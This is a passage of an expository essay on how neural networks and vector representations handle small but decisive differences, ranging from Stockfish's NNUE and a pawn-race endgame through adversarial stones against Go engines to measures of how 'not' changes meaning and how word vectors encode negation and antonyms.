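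Here w is the vector of weights for that entry, given where the king stands. A capture also subtracts the vector for the captured piece. A king move changes every entry in that king's list, so the engine has to add up that list again. The weights are whole numbers, so the engine can make and take back millions of moves without accumulating rounding errors.

In the original network, the first layer produces 256 numbers for each king. The next two layers produce 32 numbers each, and the last produces one number, the evaluation. Nearly all of the 10.5 million weights are in the first layer. A later version of Stockfish's source code has 3,072 numbers in place of the 256, followed by layers of 15 and 32.

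Developers have since changed the input as well. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) reproduces their note on "threat inputs", extra entries for pairs of pieces where one attacks the other's square. In one test this update gained about 14 Elo rating points, equivalent to scoring 52% against the previous version. The current release, Stockfish 19, keeps a reduced set of threat inputs and adds entries for pairs of pawns. It also drops the second, smaller network that previous releases used alongside the main one. The announcement doesn't include layer sizes.

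With the original input, a quiet pawn move changed two entries in each list whether it won or lost the game. With threat inputs, a move that creates or removes several attacks changes more entries than one that doesn't. The number of changed entries is therefore a slightly better guide to a move's importance than it was, but still a rough one, as a position with only three pieces shows.

### One square in a pawn race

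White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a5. Black has only a king, on e5, and it is Black's turn. The pawn needs three moves to reach a8, where it becomes a queen, and a king and queen can always beat a lone king. If Black captures the pawn or the new queen, only the kings are left and the game is a draw. White's king is too far away to help the pawn.

Black gets three moves before the pawn promotes and a fourth to capture the queen on a8. A king can move one square in any direction, including diagonally, so from e5 it is exactly four moves from a8. It goes to d6, c7 and b7 while the pawn advances, then takes the queen. From f5 it would need five moves and arrive too late. Chess players call this the rule of the square.

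| Position | Moves Black's king needs to reach a8 | Moves Black gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 4 | Draw |
| Black's king on f5 | 5 | 4 | White wins |
| Black's king on f5, pawn on a4 | 5 | 5 | Draw |
| As described, but White to move | 4 | 3 | White wins |
| White's king on h2 | 4 | 4 | Draw |

Moving Black's king by one square turns the draw into a loss, and moving the pawn back by one square restores the draw. Moving White's king from h1 to h2 doesn't change the result. In AlphaZero's planes for the current position, both king moves turn one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. If the input encodes only the three pieces, each move leaves a cosine similarity of 2/3 with the original position. Neither distance nor cosine similarity between inputs distinguishes the king move that loses from the one that doesn't affect the result.

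### How layers enlarge a difference

A very simple network can get the race right. Suppose it has one weight for each square Black's king can stand on, equal to the number of moves from that square to a8, so e5 has a weight of 4 and f5 has a weight of 5. It also has one weight for each square the pawn can stand on, equal to minus the number of moves Black gets, so a5 has a weight of −4 and a4 has a weight of −5. Another weight of 1 applies if White is to move. The network adds up the weights that apply and clips the total, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The value for Black is minus the clipped total. NNUE's layers clip in the same way, but to a different range.

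With the king on e5 and the pawn on a5, the total is 4 − 4 = 0 and the value is 0, a draw. With the king on f5, the total is 1 and the value is −1, a loss. With the king on g5, the total is 2, but clipping reduces it to 1, so the value is still −1. Moving the king from e5 to f5 turns the draw into a loss, while moving it from f5 to g5 doesn't affect the value, although the weights change by the same amount both times. As in the two-output example, a change affects the result only if it crosses a boundary.

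Larger networks can build a steep boundary over several layers. Each layer multiplies the difference between two inputs by its weights. If five layers in a row each triple a difference of 0.01, it becomes 2.43. Other differences shrink, because they point in directions where the weights are small or because clipping removes them. All the functions are continuous, but the output can still change sharply between two neighbouring positions.

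The toy network gets the race right because its weights encode the rule of the square. A trained network has to learn its boundaries from examples, and it can put them in the wrong place or make them too gradual.

### Why search helps

An engine can play out possible moves and evaluate the resulting positions instead of relying on the network's value for the current one. In the pawn race, seven moves (four by Black and three by White) are enough to reach either a queen against a lone king or two lone kings, which even a program that only counts pieces can distinguish.

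According to cp4space, Stockfish applies its network only to the positions at the ends of the lines it searches. The network in Renegade, another chess engine, works best when there are no winning captures, according to its description, because engines use search to handle tactics. An engine may not need to evaluate positions with very few pieces, because it can look up the best move in a tablebase. Silver and colleagues write that tablebases cover every position with up to six and sometimes seven pieces, although AlphaZero didn't use them.

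Stockfish scores a position by assuming that each player will choose the move rated best for that player, so one large evaluation error can change the score of the current position. AlphaZero instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a series of simulations and averages the values of the positions they reach. The simulations follow moves that the network rates as probable or that have done well so far. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets errors cancel out. If ten positions are all worth 0 and the network rates one at 0.9 and the rest correctly, the average is only 0.09, while a search that picks the highest value gets 0.9.

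The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because Stockfish now combines a learned evaluation with the supposedly riskier search and still wins engine championships. It also searches far more positions, over 500 million per second on the best hardware according to Stockfish's announcement of version 18. That version adjusts the network's evaluations using patterns it finds during the search.

Averaging simulation results can also fail, because the network's move probabilities determine which moves the search simulates. If the right move has a probability near zero, a short search may never try it.

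### Stones that shouldn't matter

A good evaluation of a position must change sharply when a small change to the position decides the game, and stay about the same when the change doesn't matter. Lan, Zhang and colleagues tested the second requirement in Go in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Late in a game, many moves achieve nothing, such as placing a stone deep inside territory that already belongs to one player.

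Lan and colleagues took positions from 99 games, some by champions and some by engines, and added either one stone or one of each colour. Their reference engine was a strong version of KataGo, an open-source Go engine, running 800 simulations per evaluation. They counted an added stone as meaningless only if it changed the reference engine's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. They then looked for two kinds of error in the engine they were testing. In a value error, its estimate of the winning chances was about right before the change but wrong by at least 50 points afterwards. In a move error, it switched from a good move to one that lowered the winning chances by at least 50 points.

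When the engines used their networks without search, the researchers could add up to two stones and find a value error in 98% to 100% of games and a move error in 92% to 97%, depending on the engine. In one example, KataGo with a short search was about to capture a large group of white stones. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones, KataGo rescued four of its own stones instead and let the white group live.

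More search reduced the errors in KataGo's results on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero (AlphaZero's predecessor) had played against itself. A search with one simulation amounts to using the network alone.

| Simulations | Value error, one stone | Value error, up to two stones | Move error, one stone | Move error, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
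| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

With one stone added, a very short search made the choice of move worse. Errors were less common at 50 simulations, but Lan and colleagues still found a move error in 13 of the 19 games.

These are the percentages of games in which the researchers found at least one bad position among about 600,000 altered positions per game. They show that serious errors exist in most games, but not that an extra stone usually causes one. Lan and colleagues also had no systematic way to steer an engine into these positions during play.

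The errors seem to be real. Three amateur players looked at 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They also recognized every bad move by a network without search as a mistake, but only 70% of those by an engine with search.

Part of the explanation is the way the engines encode a position. Their input includes recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and the added stones took the place of the latest moves, so a change that a Go player would call trivial was a larger change to the input. In the example with the white group, KataGo's network found the right move again when its input showed a nearby white stone as the last move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's move probabilities over two orders of the same moves, move errors fell from 84% to 58% of games with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two, so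 the order of moves can't be the whole problem.

Lan and colleagues suggested training engines on the bad positions, but later research suggests this may be hard to do successfully. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo in complete games by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. In "Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat all three. These attackers play whole games instead of adding irrelevant stones, so the results don't show whether training can remove the errors that Lan and colleagues found, but they do suggest that correcting known mistakes leaves similar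 ones behind.

### What learned vectors for chess put close together

Researchers have also trained vectors for chess directly, hoping that similar pieces, moves or positions will end up close together. Kapicioglu (2020), in *Chess2vec*, started with the pieces and proposed learning their vectors. The usual encoding instead gives each of the twelve combinations of piece and colour a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so all of them are equally far apart, as are tokens encoded this way.

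Two studies treated a game as a text and learned a move's vector from the moves near it, just as a word's vector can be learned from the words near it. *You shall know a piece by the company it keeps* (2024) found that moves by the same kind of piece tend to form clusters, most clearly in the endgame. In *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), the seven nearest neighbours of "exd8=Q", in which a pawn captures on d8 and becomes a queen, were all captures, and five were also promotions.

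These neighbours share a pattern, but their results may differ. The move "exd8=Q" can win one game and allow checkmate in another, but this method gives it the same vector in every game. That vector can at best reflect how the move turns out on average.

A vector for a whole position could in principle do better. *RePAIR* (2026) trained a network to fill in missing parts of a sequence of positions, without teaching it to play. In two-dimensional plots of its vectors, positions cluster by phase of the game, by opening and by the tactical idea of a puzzle. These are again mostly similarities of pattern. The two versions of the pawn race, with Black's king on e5 or f5, belong to the same phase and contain the same pieces, so their vectors would probably be close together despite the different results.

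To evaluate the two positions correctly, a network with a value output has to separate them in a direction that affects the value, but they can otherwise remain close.

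## Ways to measure how much "not" changes a meaning

In the pawn race, the rules of chess determine whether putting Black's king one square further away changes the result. A sentence has no such result to check, so whether "not" makes a small or a large change depends heavily on what one chooses to measure.

The simplest measure is how many words two sentences share. Adding "not" to "a sea turtle is hunting for fish" makes an eight-word sentence that shares seven words with the original. This measure requires no theory of meaning, and sentences that share most of their words usually have much of their meaning in common. But it treats "not" like any other short addition, such as "now".

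### Truth conditions

Many philosophers and linguists identify a sentence's meaning with its truth conditions, the situations in which it is true. *Truth, topicality, and transparency* quotes versions of this view from Ludwig Wittgenstein, David Lewis and several others. In M. J. Cresswell's version, which is the easiest to calculate with, a sentence's meaning is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which it is true.

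Suppose worlds differ only in whether it is raining, whether it is windy and whether it is cold. If these facts are independent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds, and "it is raining" is true in four of them. The table compares this sentence with others.

| Compared with "it is raining" | Situations where both are true | Situations where at least one is true | Situations where exactly one is true |
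|---|---|---|---|
| It is not raining | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| It is windy | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| It is raining and windy | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| It is windy but not raining | 0 | 6 | 6 |

"It is raining" shares two of six situations with the unrelated sentence "it is windy" and none with its own negation. In the last column, the negation is the only sentence that differs from the original in all eight situations, which is the largest change this measure allows.

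That suits anyone who has to decide what to believe, though it may sound odd. Someone who accepts that it is raining must reject "it is not raining" but can still believe anything about the wind.

### Contradictories, contraries and scope

"It is raining" and "it is not raining" are contradictories, since exactly one of them is true in any situation. "Good" and "bad" are contraries, since a meal can't be both but can be neither.

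The linguist András Kornai argues in *Dyadic negation in natural language* (2024) that negation in ordinary language doesn't work like the negation operator in logic. In one example, someone on a ladder is ordered to "move up!" and wants to disobey. They could move down, move sideways or stay put. "Don't move up" allows all three, while "move down" allows only the first. Taken literally, "not" therefore rules out less than an opposite word does. Experiments on phrases like "not good" test whether people take it literally.

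Kornai concludes that the logical rule that two negations cancel does not hold in natural language. The ladder example supports this for contraries, because a contrary of "move down" could be "stay put" just as well as "move up". But if "not" covers every remaining option, "not not move up" does mean "move up". The example seems to show that English has several kinds of opposition and that the rule holds for one of them.

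The effect of "not" also depends on its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. Suppose three people were invited, which again gives eight possibilities for who came. "All came" is true in one of them, and "Not all came" is true in the other seven. "All did not come" can mean the same as "Not all came", but it can also mean that nobody came, which is true in only one. These two readings differ in truth in six of the eight situations, but a measure of wording can't distinguish them because they have the same words in the same order.

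"All came" and "not all came" are contradictories, while "all came" and "nobody came" are contraries, since perhaps only one guest turned up.

### Subject matter

Truth conditions don't capture what a sentence is about. "Two plus two is four" and "every triangle has three sides" are both true in every possible world, so they have the same meaning under Cresswell's definition, even though one is about numbers and the other is about triangles.

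Lewis treated a subject matter as a partition, a division of the possible worlds into groups so that every world belongs to exactly one. *Subject Matter* explains that a partition can also be seen as a question whose complete answers are the groups. "Is it raining?" divides the eight situations into two groups of four. "It is raining" picks out one group and "it is not raining" picks out the other. "Not" changes the answer but not the question, so by this measure it changes nothing. Replacing "raining" with "windy" would change the question.

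Other philosophers define subject matter differently. Stephen Yablo defines it by the ways a sentence can be true and the ways it can be false. Negation swaps the two, so a sentence and its negation have the same subject matter. Kit Fine uses states, which are parts of a world, such as rain. *On the Notion of Aboutness in Logical Semantics* credits his theory with explaining how sentences that are true in every world can still be about different things. On his account, a sentence and its negation share their subject matter only if it includes both the states that would make the sentence true and those that would make it false. If it includes only the states that would make a sentence true, rain is part of the subject matter of "it is raining" but not of its negation.

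The best argument for this measure is how people look for information. Someone looking up whether coffee causes heart disease wants both the studies that conclude it does and those that conclude it doesn't, and a librarian would shelve them together.

The two measures can be compatible. *Truth, topicality, and transparency* describes the growing popularity of theories that give each sentence both truth conditions and a subject matter. On such a theory, "not" completely reverses the truth conditions and normally keeps the subject matter the same.

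### How people rate contradictory sentences

*A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, 2014) introduced SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of English sentences. It includes people's ratings of contradictory sentences.

Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) made the pairs in *SemEval-2014 Task 1* by simplifying descriptions of photographs and short videos, then writing up to three variations on each. The variations on "a sea turtle is hunting for fish" were "a sea turtle is hunting for food", "a sea turtle is not hunting for fish" and "a fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea". They also paired some sentences at random.

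Ten people judged each pair, five seeing the sentences in each order. They rated how related the two meanings were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the pair's score is the average rating. They also judged whether one sentence entailed the other (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicted it, or did neither (neutral), and the majority vote decided the label.

The table combines the two halves of the dataset. The means are estimates that place each pair in the middle of its range.

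| Label | Pairs | Score 1–2 | Score 2–3 | Score 3–4 | Score 4–5 | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2,821 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% | 4.4 |
| Contradiction | 1,424 | 0% | 8% | 70% | 22% | 3.6 |
| Neutral | 5,595 | 16% | 22% | 49% | 12% | 3.1 |

Contradictory sentences therefore counted as fairly closely related, and no pair fell in the lowest range. The neutral average is lower partly because it includes the random pairs.

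These ratings reflect shared subject matter much better than shared truth conditions, but the researchers had asked about relatedness. A person can call two sentences both closely related and completely incompatible without contradiction. Marelli and colleagues blur the distinction between relatedness and similarity when they describe the rating task as predicting "the degree of semantic similarity".

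Subject matter is harder to separate from wording, because most of the contradictory pairs share both. One team in a competition on SICK could detect 86.4% of the contradictions just by checking for negative words. A simple count of shared words had a correlation of 0.63 with the relatedness scores, where 1 would be perfect. The same count got only 56.2% of the labels right, slightly less than the 56.7% that answering "neutral" every time would have got.

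Wording can't fully explain the ratings, though. "Two children are lying in the snow and are making snow angels" scored only 2.9 with "Two angels are making snow on the lying children", although they share most of their words. A sentence about boys playing outdoors and a man smiling nearby scored 3.6 with "There is no boy playing outdoors and there is no man smiling".

The sentences in that second pair are contraries rather than a strict negation, because both are false if the boys are playing but the man isn't smiling. SICK's contradiction label covers both kinds of pair. The label also depends on the assumption that both sentences are about the same thing, since "a sea turtle is hunting for fish" and "a sea turtle is not hunting for fish" can both be true of different turtles.

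### Information

Shannon's measure of information depends on how probable an event was beforehand. An event with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits (Demberg and Crocker, 2017, *Is natural language a good code?*). Learning that an event with a probability of one half has happened gives one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another.

Suppose someone knows only that a city is in one of 195 countries, all equally likely. "The city is in France" has a probability of 1/195, so it gives them log₂(195), or about 7.6 bits of information. "The city is not in France" has a probability of 194/195 and gives them only about 0.007 bits, so here "not" removes nearly all of the information.

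It can also do the opposite. If a lift works 99% of the time, "the lift is working" carries about 0.014 bits and "the lift is not working" about 6.6. In general,

information in "not A" − information in "A" = log₂(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of A. The difference is negative for unlikely claims, positive for likely ones and zero when p is one half.

Only this measure explains why "not" seems to matter so much more in some sentences than in others. Kornai similarly defines the word "blind" as lacking sight, and notes that "blind person" makes sense while "blind stone" is odd, because nobody expects a stone to see. A denial is most useful when it removes something people would otherwise assume.

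But this measure depends on probabilities that vary from listener to listener, and a listener rarely treats all the alternatives as equally likely ("not a dog" suggests a cat more than a teapot). It also measures only the amount of information. If rain has a probability of one half, "it is raining" and "it is not raining" each carry one bit, though they would lead people to do opposite things.

### Kornai's estimate

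Bits can also measure how hard a sentence's words are to predict, regardless of what they reveal about the world. Kornai uses this measure to argue that logical structure accounts for "no more than 12–16%" of a sentence's information. He treats grammatical negation as "a small appendage" to a theory mainly about words.

Kornai (2025), in *Semicompositionality*, sets out the calculation. He puts the information in a word at 12 to 16 bits. (Kornai (2024), in *Vector Semantics*, calculates 12.67 for English and 15.41 for Hungarian.) For logical structure he uses the parse tree, which records how the words group together. If each branching joins two parts, the number of possible trees for n words is approximately

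4ⁿ / (√π · n^1.5)

The logarithm of this number is less than 2n, so choosing a tree takes less than 2 bits per word. Two bits are an eighth to a sixth of the 12 to 16 bits in a word.

The estimate is rough. *Lexicography for semanticists* (Kornai 2024) puts the share of syntax between 0.8% and 12% instead. The figure for words is based on their overall frequencies. Words are easier to predict in context, which would make the share of syntax larger, but many of the possible trees are ungrammatical, which would make it smaller. By the exact version of Kornai's formula, a tree takes at most 5.4 bits for five words and 32.6 bits for twenty, so the limit rises from 1.1 to 1.6 bits per word. This doesn't support Kornai's claim that the share falls as sentences get longer.

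More seriously, a parse tree is a poor stand-in for negation. It can record scope, because "not" groups with different words in the two readings of "all did not come". But "not" is itself a word, so Kornai's method counts its bits under words rather than structure.

His broader point still holds. Polarity, the choice between affirming and denying, has two options, so it carries at most one bit on average. By his figures, a ten-word sentence carries at least 120 bits, so polarity accounts for less than 1% of the information.

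On the truth-conditional view, however, this small share of the information can decide what a person should believe or do. In "The mushrooms in the brown basket by the kitchen door are not poisonous", nearly all the bits identify the mushrooms, and at most one indicates whether the cook should serve them. Marelli and colleagues asked people about contradiction as well as relatedness because they assumed that understanding a sentence means knowing when it is true.

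The reply is correct, but it doesn't refute Kornai, who estimated the quantity of information, not its importance. The one decisive bit would also be of little use without the others, since a cook who heard only "not poisonous" wouldn't know which basket to take.

### What the vectors would have to be like

The simplest way to turn truth conditions into vectors is to use one entry for each of the eight situations. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the cosine similarity between "it is raining" and its negation is 0, and between "it is raining" and "it is windy" it is 0.5. If false is −1 instead, the two values become −1 and 0. The second method makes a negation the exact opposite of the original, but it can also give a high similarity to two sentences that can't both be true. Across the 195 countries, "the city is in France" and "the city is in Spain" are both false in 193 cases, so their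 cosine is 0.98.

To capture truth conditions, a readout must therefore be able to distinguish the vector for a sentence from the vector for its negation, and reject one if it accepts the other. This doesn't require any particular angle between the two vectors.

| Measure | What it requires of the vectors |
|---|---|
| Wording | Adding "not" moves a vector about as far as adding any other short word |
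| Truth conditions | A readout can separate a sentence from its negation and treats them as incompatible |
| Subject matter | A sentence and its negation match in whatever part of the vector encodes the topic |
| Information | A sentence's effect on the predicted facts grows with its improbability, so "not in Australia" changes little and "the lift is not working" changes a lot |

One set of vectors can meet the requirements for both truth conditions and subject matter. Let the first two coordinates encode the topic and the third encode polarity, so that "it is raining" is (5, 0, 1), "it is not raining" is (5, 0, −1) and "it is windy" is (0, 5, 1). The cosine between "it is raining" and "it is not raining" is 24/26, or 0.92, while the cosine between "it is raining" and "it is windy" is 0.04. A program that ranks sentences by cosine would treat the negation as almost the same sentence, but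 a linear probe would separate the two by the sign of the third coordinate.

In general, if the topic part has length s and the polarity coordinate is p or −p, the cosine between a sentence and its negation is

(s² − p²) / (s² + p²)

The cosine between a phrase and its negation can be anywhere between −1 and 1, depending on how large the polarity component is relative to the topic component. A high cosine between "good" and "not good" therefore isn't evidence that a network has lost the "not". Probes and interventions are better ways to test whether it has.

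A single polarity coordinate is also too simple for many sentences, because it could not by itself distinguish "not good" from "bad", or "not all came" from "nobody came". To distinguish the second pair, the vector has to encode which part of the sentence "not" applies to, much as Othello-GPT's hidden states have to encode which square each label belongs to.

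## Word vectors: opposite words and formulas for "not"

Programs learned useful word vectors well before today's language models. These older vectors are a simple place to look for negation, because each word has a single vector that no later layers change.

### Learning a word from its neighbours

According to the distributional hypothesis, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Someone who has never seen the word "mulligatawny" can tell from "a bowl of hot mulligatawny" that it is probably a soup.

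Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, turns this hypothesis into a prediction task. A common version trains as follows:

1. The program gives every word two random vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour.
2. It goes through a large text and pairs each word with the words a few places to either side.
3. For each pair, it takes the dot product of the centre word's vector w and the neighbour's vector c, then applies the sigmoid function σ. The result is its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the text.
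4. It also pairs the centre word with a few words drawn at random, for which the probability should be low.
5. Gradient descent moves w towards real neighbours and away from random words:

real neighbour c: new w = w + η(1 − σ(w·c))c

random word n: new w = w − ησ(w·n)n

Here η is the step size. The neighbours' vectors move in the same way.

Suppose "hot" starts at (1, 0) and "cold" at (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Both occur next to "water", whose neighbour vector is (1, 1). Each word's dot product with that vector is 1, and σ(1) is 0.731, so with a step size of 1 each word moves by (1 − 0.731) × (1, 1), or (0.269, 0.269). This puts "hot" at (1.269, 0.269) and "cold" at (0.269, 1.269), and raises their cosine similarity to 0.41. If "water" stays where it is, a second step raises the cosine to 0.56.

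"Hot" and "cold" also share neighbours such as "weather", "drink" and "too", which makes their vectors more alike. Neighbours such as "oven" and "ice" make the vectors less alike, but nothing in the procedure marks the two words as opposites.

Negated words have the same problem. In *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) compare "A dog was barking" with "No dog was barking". A vector for "no dog" learned from its contexts will be very similar to the vector for "dog".

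### How close opposites are

The linguist Lynne Murphy defines antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties but one. By this definition, the vectors of antonyms should be nearly as close as those of synonyms. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) looked up the vectors for a large collection of antonym and synonym pairs in five models: word2vec, a similar model called GloVe, Google's language model BERT, and two embedding models from OpenAI. For comparison, Luisto also shuffled the antonyms and the synonyms separately into random pairs. The cosine similarities of antonyms and synonyms had much the same distribution, and so did those of the two shuffled sets.

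Luisto tested whether a classifier could still tell antonyms from synonyms, using words that did not appear in the training pairs. Logistic regression, a linear classifier of the kind used as a probe, got between 47% and 52% right, no better than guessing. A small neural network got between 64% and 85% right, with the best result on the larger OpenAI model.

The linear classifier's failure may be weak evidence about what the vectors contain. Luisto's study mainly used differences, such as the vector for "cold" minus the vector for "hot". If that difference is d, reversing the words gives −d. Both are differences between antonyms, but a weighted sum that is positive for one is negative for the other. If the pairs are in arbitrary order, a linear classifier can therefore learn little from such differences, even if they contain the information. The probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT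 failed for a similar reason.

Luisto's main observation was that the differences formed a swirl in every model when a method called UMAP plotted them in two dimensions. Luisto argues that the swirl is real but has no explanation for it. The swirl mostly disappeared with other plotting methods or another measure of distance, so it is weak evidence about how the vectors encode opposites.

Earlier studies that Luisto reviews suggest that antonymy has no single direction. Different properties separate "hot" from "cold" and "rich" from "poor", so each pair can differ along its own few dimensions. One of these studies applied a light non-linear map to word2vec and GloVe vectors, which cleanly separated the cosines of synonyms from those of antonyms. The original vectors must therefore contain enough information to distinguish the two.

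Newer models also give opposites similar vectors. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, chose 1,200 words and had a language model write sentences around them. They then edited the text before each chosen word, either replacing a word with its antonym or adding a negation, and measured how much the vectors changed direction. No model they tested, old or new, showed the large change they expected from reversing the meaning. They suggest that a single changed word had little effect because the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

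However, negating a sentence or replacing a word with its antonym can hardly turn the vector as a whole and still be easy to detect in a few of its entries, so a small overall change doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the difference. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) scored each entry of BERT's vectors using several statistical tests of whether it differs between the two versions of a sentence. For negation, 13 entries scored at least 0.8, and the highest scored 0.9987. Antonyms gave similar results.

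Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues (2016) adjusted trained word vectors using a list of known synonyms and antonyms. They moved synonyms together and antonyms apart, while trying to keep each word's other neighbours in place. They aimed to make antonyms' vectors perpendicular rather than opposite.

Training vectors to separate antonyms makes antonyms easier to detect. In results that Luisto collects, the ICE-NET classifier scored 0.789 out of 1 with ordinary vectors and 0.886 with vectors trained this way. But part of the gain may come from the training lists, which could include some of the test pairs.

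### Not a dog, but a wolf

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that a theory of negation needs opposites to be close together, whereas methods that push them apart treat that closeness as a defect. Logically, "This is not a dog" leaves everything else open. But "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" sounds natural and "This is not a dog, it is a screwdriver" sounds absurd, because a wolf is easier to mistake for a dog.

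To test this, Kruszewski and colleagues paired 50 nouns with possible alternatives from several sources, which gave 2,649 pairs. At least ten people rated each pair from 1 to 5 for plausibility in two sentences. One was "This is not an X, it is a Y", while the other was "There is no X here, but there is a Y". The researchers kept the pairs on which raters agreed reasonably well, 1,231 for one sentence and 1,203 for the other. The table shows the median ratings.

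| Source of the alternative | Example | "This is not an X, it is a Y" | "There is no X here, but there is a Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word vectors | lizard, iguana | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Narrower categories | shirt, T-shirt | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Same broader category | bottle, bath | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Word associations | giraffe, trees | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Similar appearance | dress, trousers | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Broader categories | trumpet, instrument | 1.6 | 2.0 |
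| Same use | | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Random nouns | broccoli, firm | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Whether a negation is reasonable depends on the sentence as well as the words. "There is no castle here, but there is a prince" is reasonable, because castles and princes belong to the same situations. "This is not a castle, it is a prince" is not, because nobody would confuse the two.

Kruszewski and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from word vectors. They counted how often words occurred together in the sentences of a 2.8-billion-word text collection, gave more weight to combinations that were more common than expected by chance, and compressed the counts into vectors of 300 numbers. The cosine between X and Y correlated at 0.86 with the ratings for "This is not an X, it is a Y" and at 0.893 with those for the other sentence. The researchers' own ratings, which they used as an estimate of the best possible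 score, correlated at 0.885 and 0.928.

Plain similarity therefore came close to the ceiling. Training another model on the ratings, with separate vectors for phrases such as "this is not a hawk", added only about one percentage point. Leaving out the alternatives that came from word vectors made little difference, so the result isn't circular. But the test was fairly easy, because about a third of the remaining pairs were random, and dropping pairs on which raters disagreed tends to remove the middling ones, which are the hardest to predict.

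The paper's title states that this is not logical negation. The negated word itself gets the highest similarity score, but "This is not a dog, it is a dog" is a contradiction. Synonyms cause the same problem: "This is not an automobile, it is a car" should get a very low rating, but the cosine would be very high. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain too few synonyms to expose this problem. They suggest a scoring rule that gives a low probability to any word too similar to the negated one.

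Their results support keeping "dog" close to "wolf", so that a program can guess what "not a dog" might be. They don't show that the vector for "not a dog" should be close to that for "dog". Kruszewski and colleagues propose treating "not" as an operation that takes a word and returns probabilities for what might come next, rather than giving the negated phrase a fixed vector.

### Formulas for "not"

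Other researchers have designed formulas that turn a vector into its negation. The simplest would add a fixed vector for "not", but a second "not" would then move the result further from the original vector instead of back to it.

Three colours can serve as a test. Let the first coordinate be 2 for any colour, and let the other two place the hue on a circle:

- blue = (2, 1, 0)
- red = (2, −0.5, 0.87)
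- yellow = (2, −0.5, −0.87)

Any two of them have a cosine of 0.7.

#### Removing a direction

In 2003 Dominic Widdows proposed a formula for searches such as "rock" without "music". It removes the part of one vector that lies along the other:

A NOT B = A − ((A·B) / (B·B))B

*Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) describes the result for this search as the parts of "rock" that have nothing to do with music. Suppose "stone" is (1, 0), "rock" is (2, 3) and "music" is (1, 3). The dot product of "rock" and "music" is 11, and that of "music" with itself is 10, so the formula gives

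(2, 3) − 1.1 × (1, 3) = (0.9, −0.3)

This is perpendicular to "music", and its cosine with "stone" is 0.95, up from 0.55 for "rock".

For colours the formula removes too much. A red thing is already not blue, so "red NOT blue" should still mean red, but the formula gives (2, −0.5, 0.87) − 0.7 × (2, 1, 0) = (0.6, −1.2, 0.87). The coordinate for being a colour drops from 2 to 0.6 because red shares it with blue. Kruszewski and colleagues make the same objection with "Italian but not Roman", which describes someone who still has a lot in common with Romans.

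The formula also needs two vectors, so it can't represent "not blue" alone. Applying it a second time changes nothing, because the first application already removed the part along "blue". A double negation does return to "blue" if "not blue" is defined as the set of all vectors perpendicular to "blue", because the vectors perpendicular to that whole set are the multiples of "blue". But this makes "not blue" a set of vectors rather than a single direction like "blue".

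#### Exchanging true and false

Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark (2010) applied negation to sentences instead. In their simplest case, a true sentence has the vector (1, 0) and a false one has (0, 1). "Not" is the swap matrix [0 1; 1 0], which exchanges the two numbers. If "the car is blue" has the vector (1, 0), then "the car is not blue" has (0, 1), and applying "not" again restores (1, 0).

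This matches negation in logic, where "the car is not blue" is true of both a red car and a yellow one. But the vector holds only the truth value, so "the car is not blue" has the same vector as every other sentence with that truth value. On the measures of meaning compared earlier, the vector keeps truth but loses subject matter.

The swap doesn't help with ordinary word vectors. Swapping two coordinates of "blue" would move information about its hue into the coordinate for being a colour. Kruszewski and colleagues doubt that swapping the entries of vectors learned from text would capture negation.

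#### Keeping the domain and reversing the value

Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, proposed splitting a word's vector into a domain, such as colour, and a value, such as blue. Negation leaves the domain d alone, then reverses the value v and shrinks it:

not (d, v) = (d, −μv), where μ is between 0 and 1

The shrinking reflects their observation that "good" is more positive than "not bad". Suppose "good" is (1, 1), "bad" is (1, −1) and μ is 0.5.

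| Phrase | Domain | Value | Cosine with "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not bad | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| not not good | 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| not not bad | 1 | −0.25 | 0.86 |
| not good | 1 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| bad | 1 | −1 | 1 |

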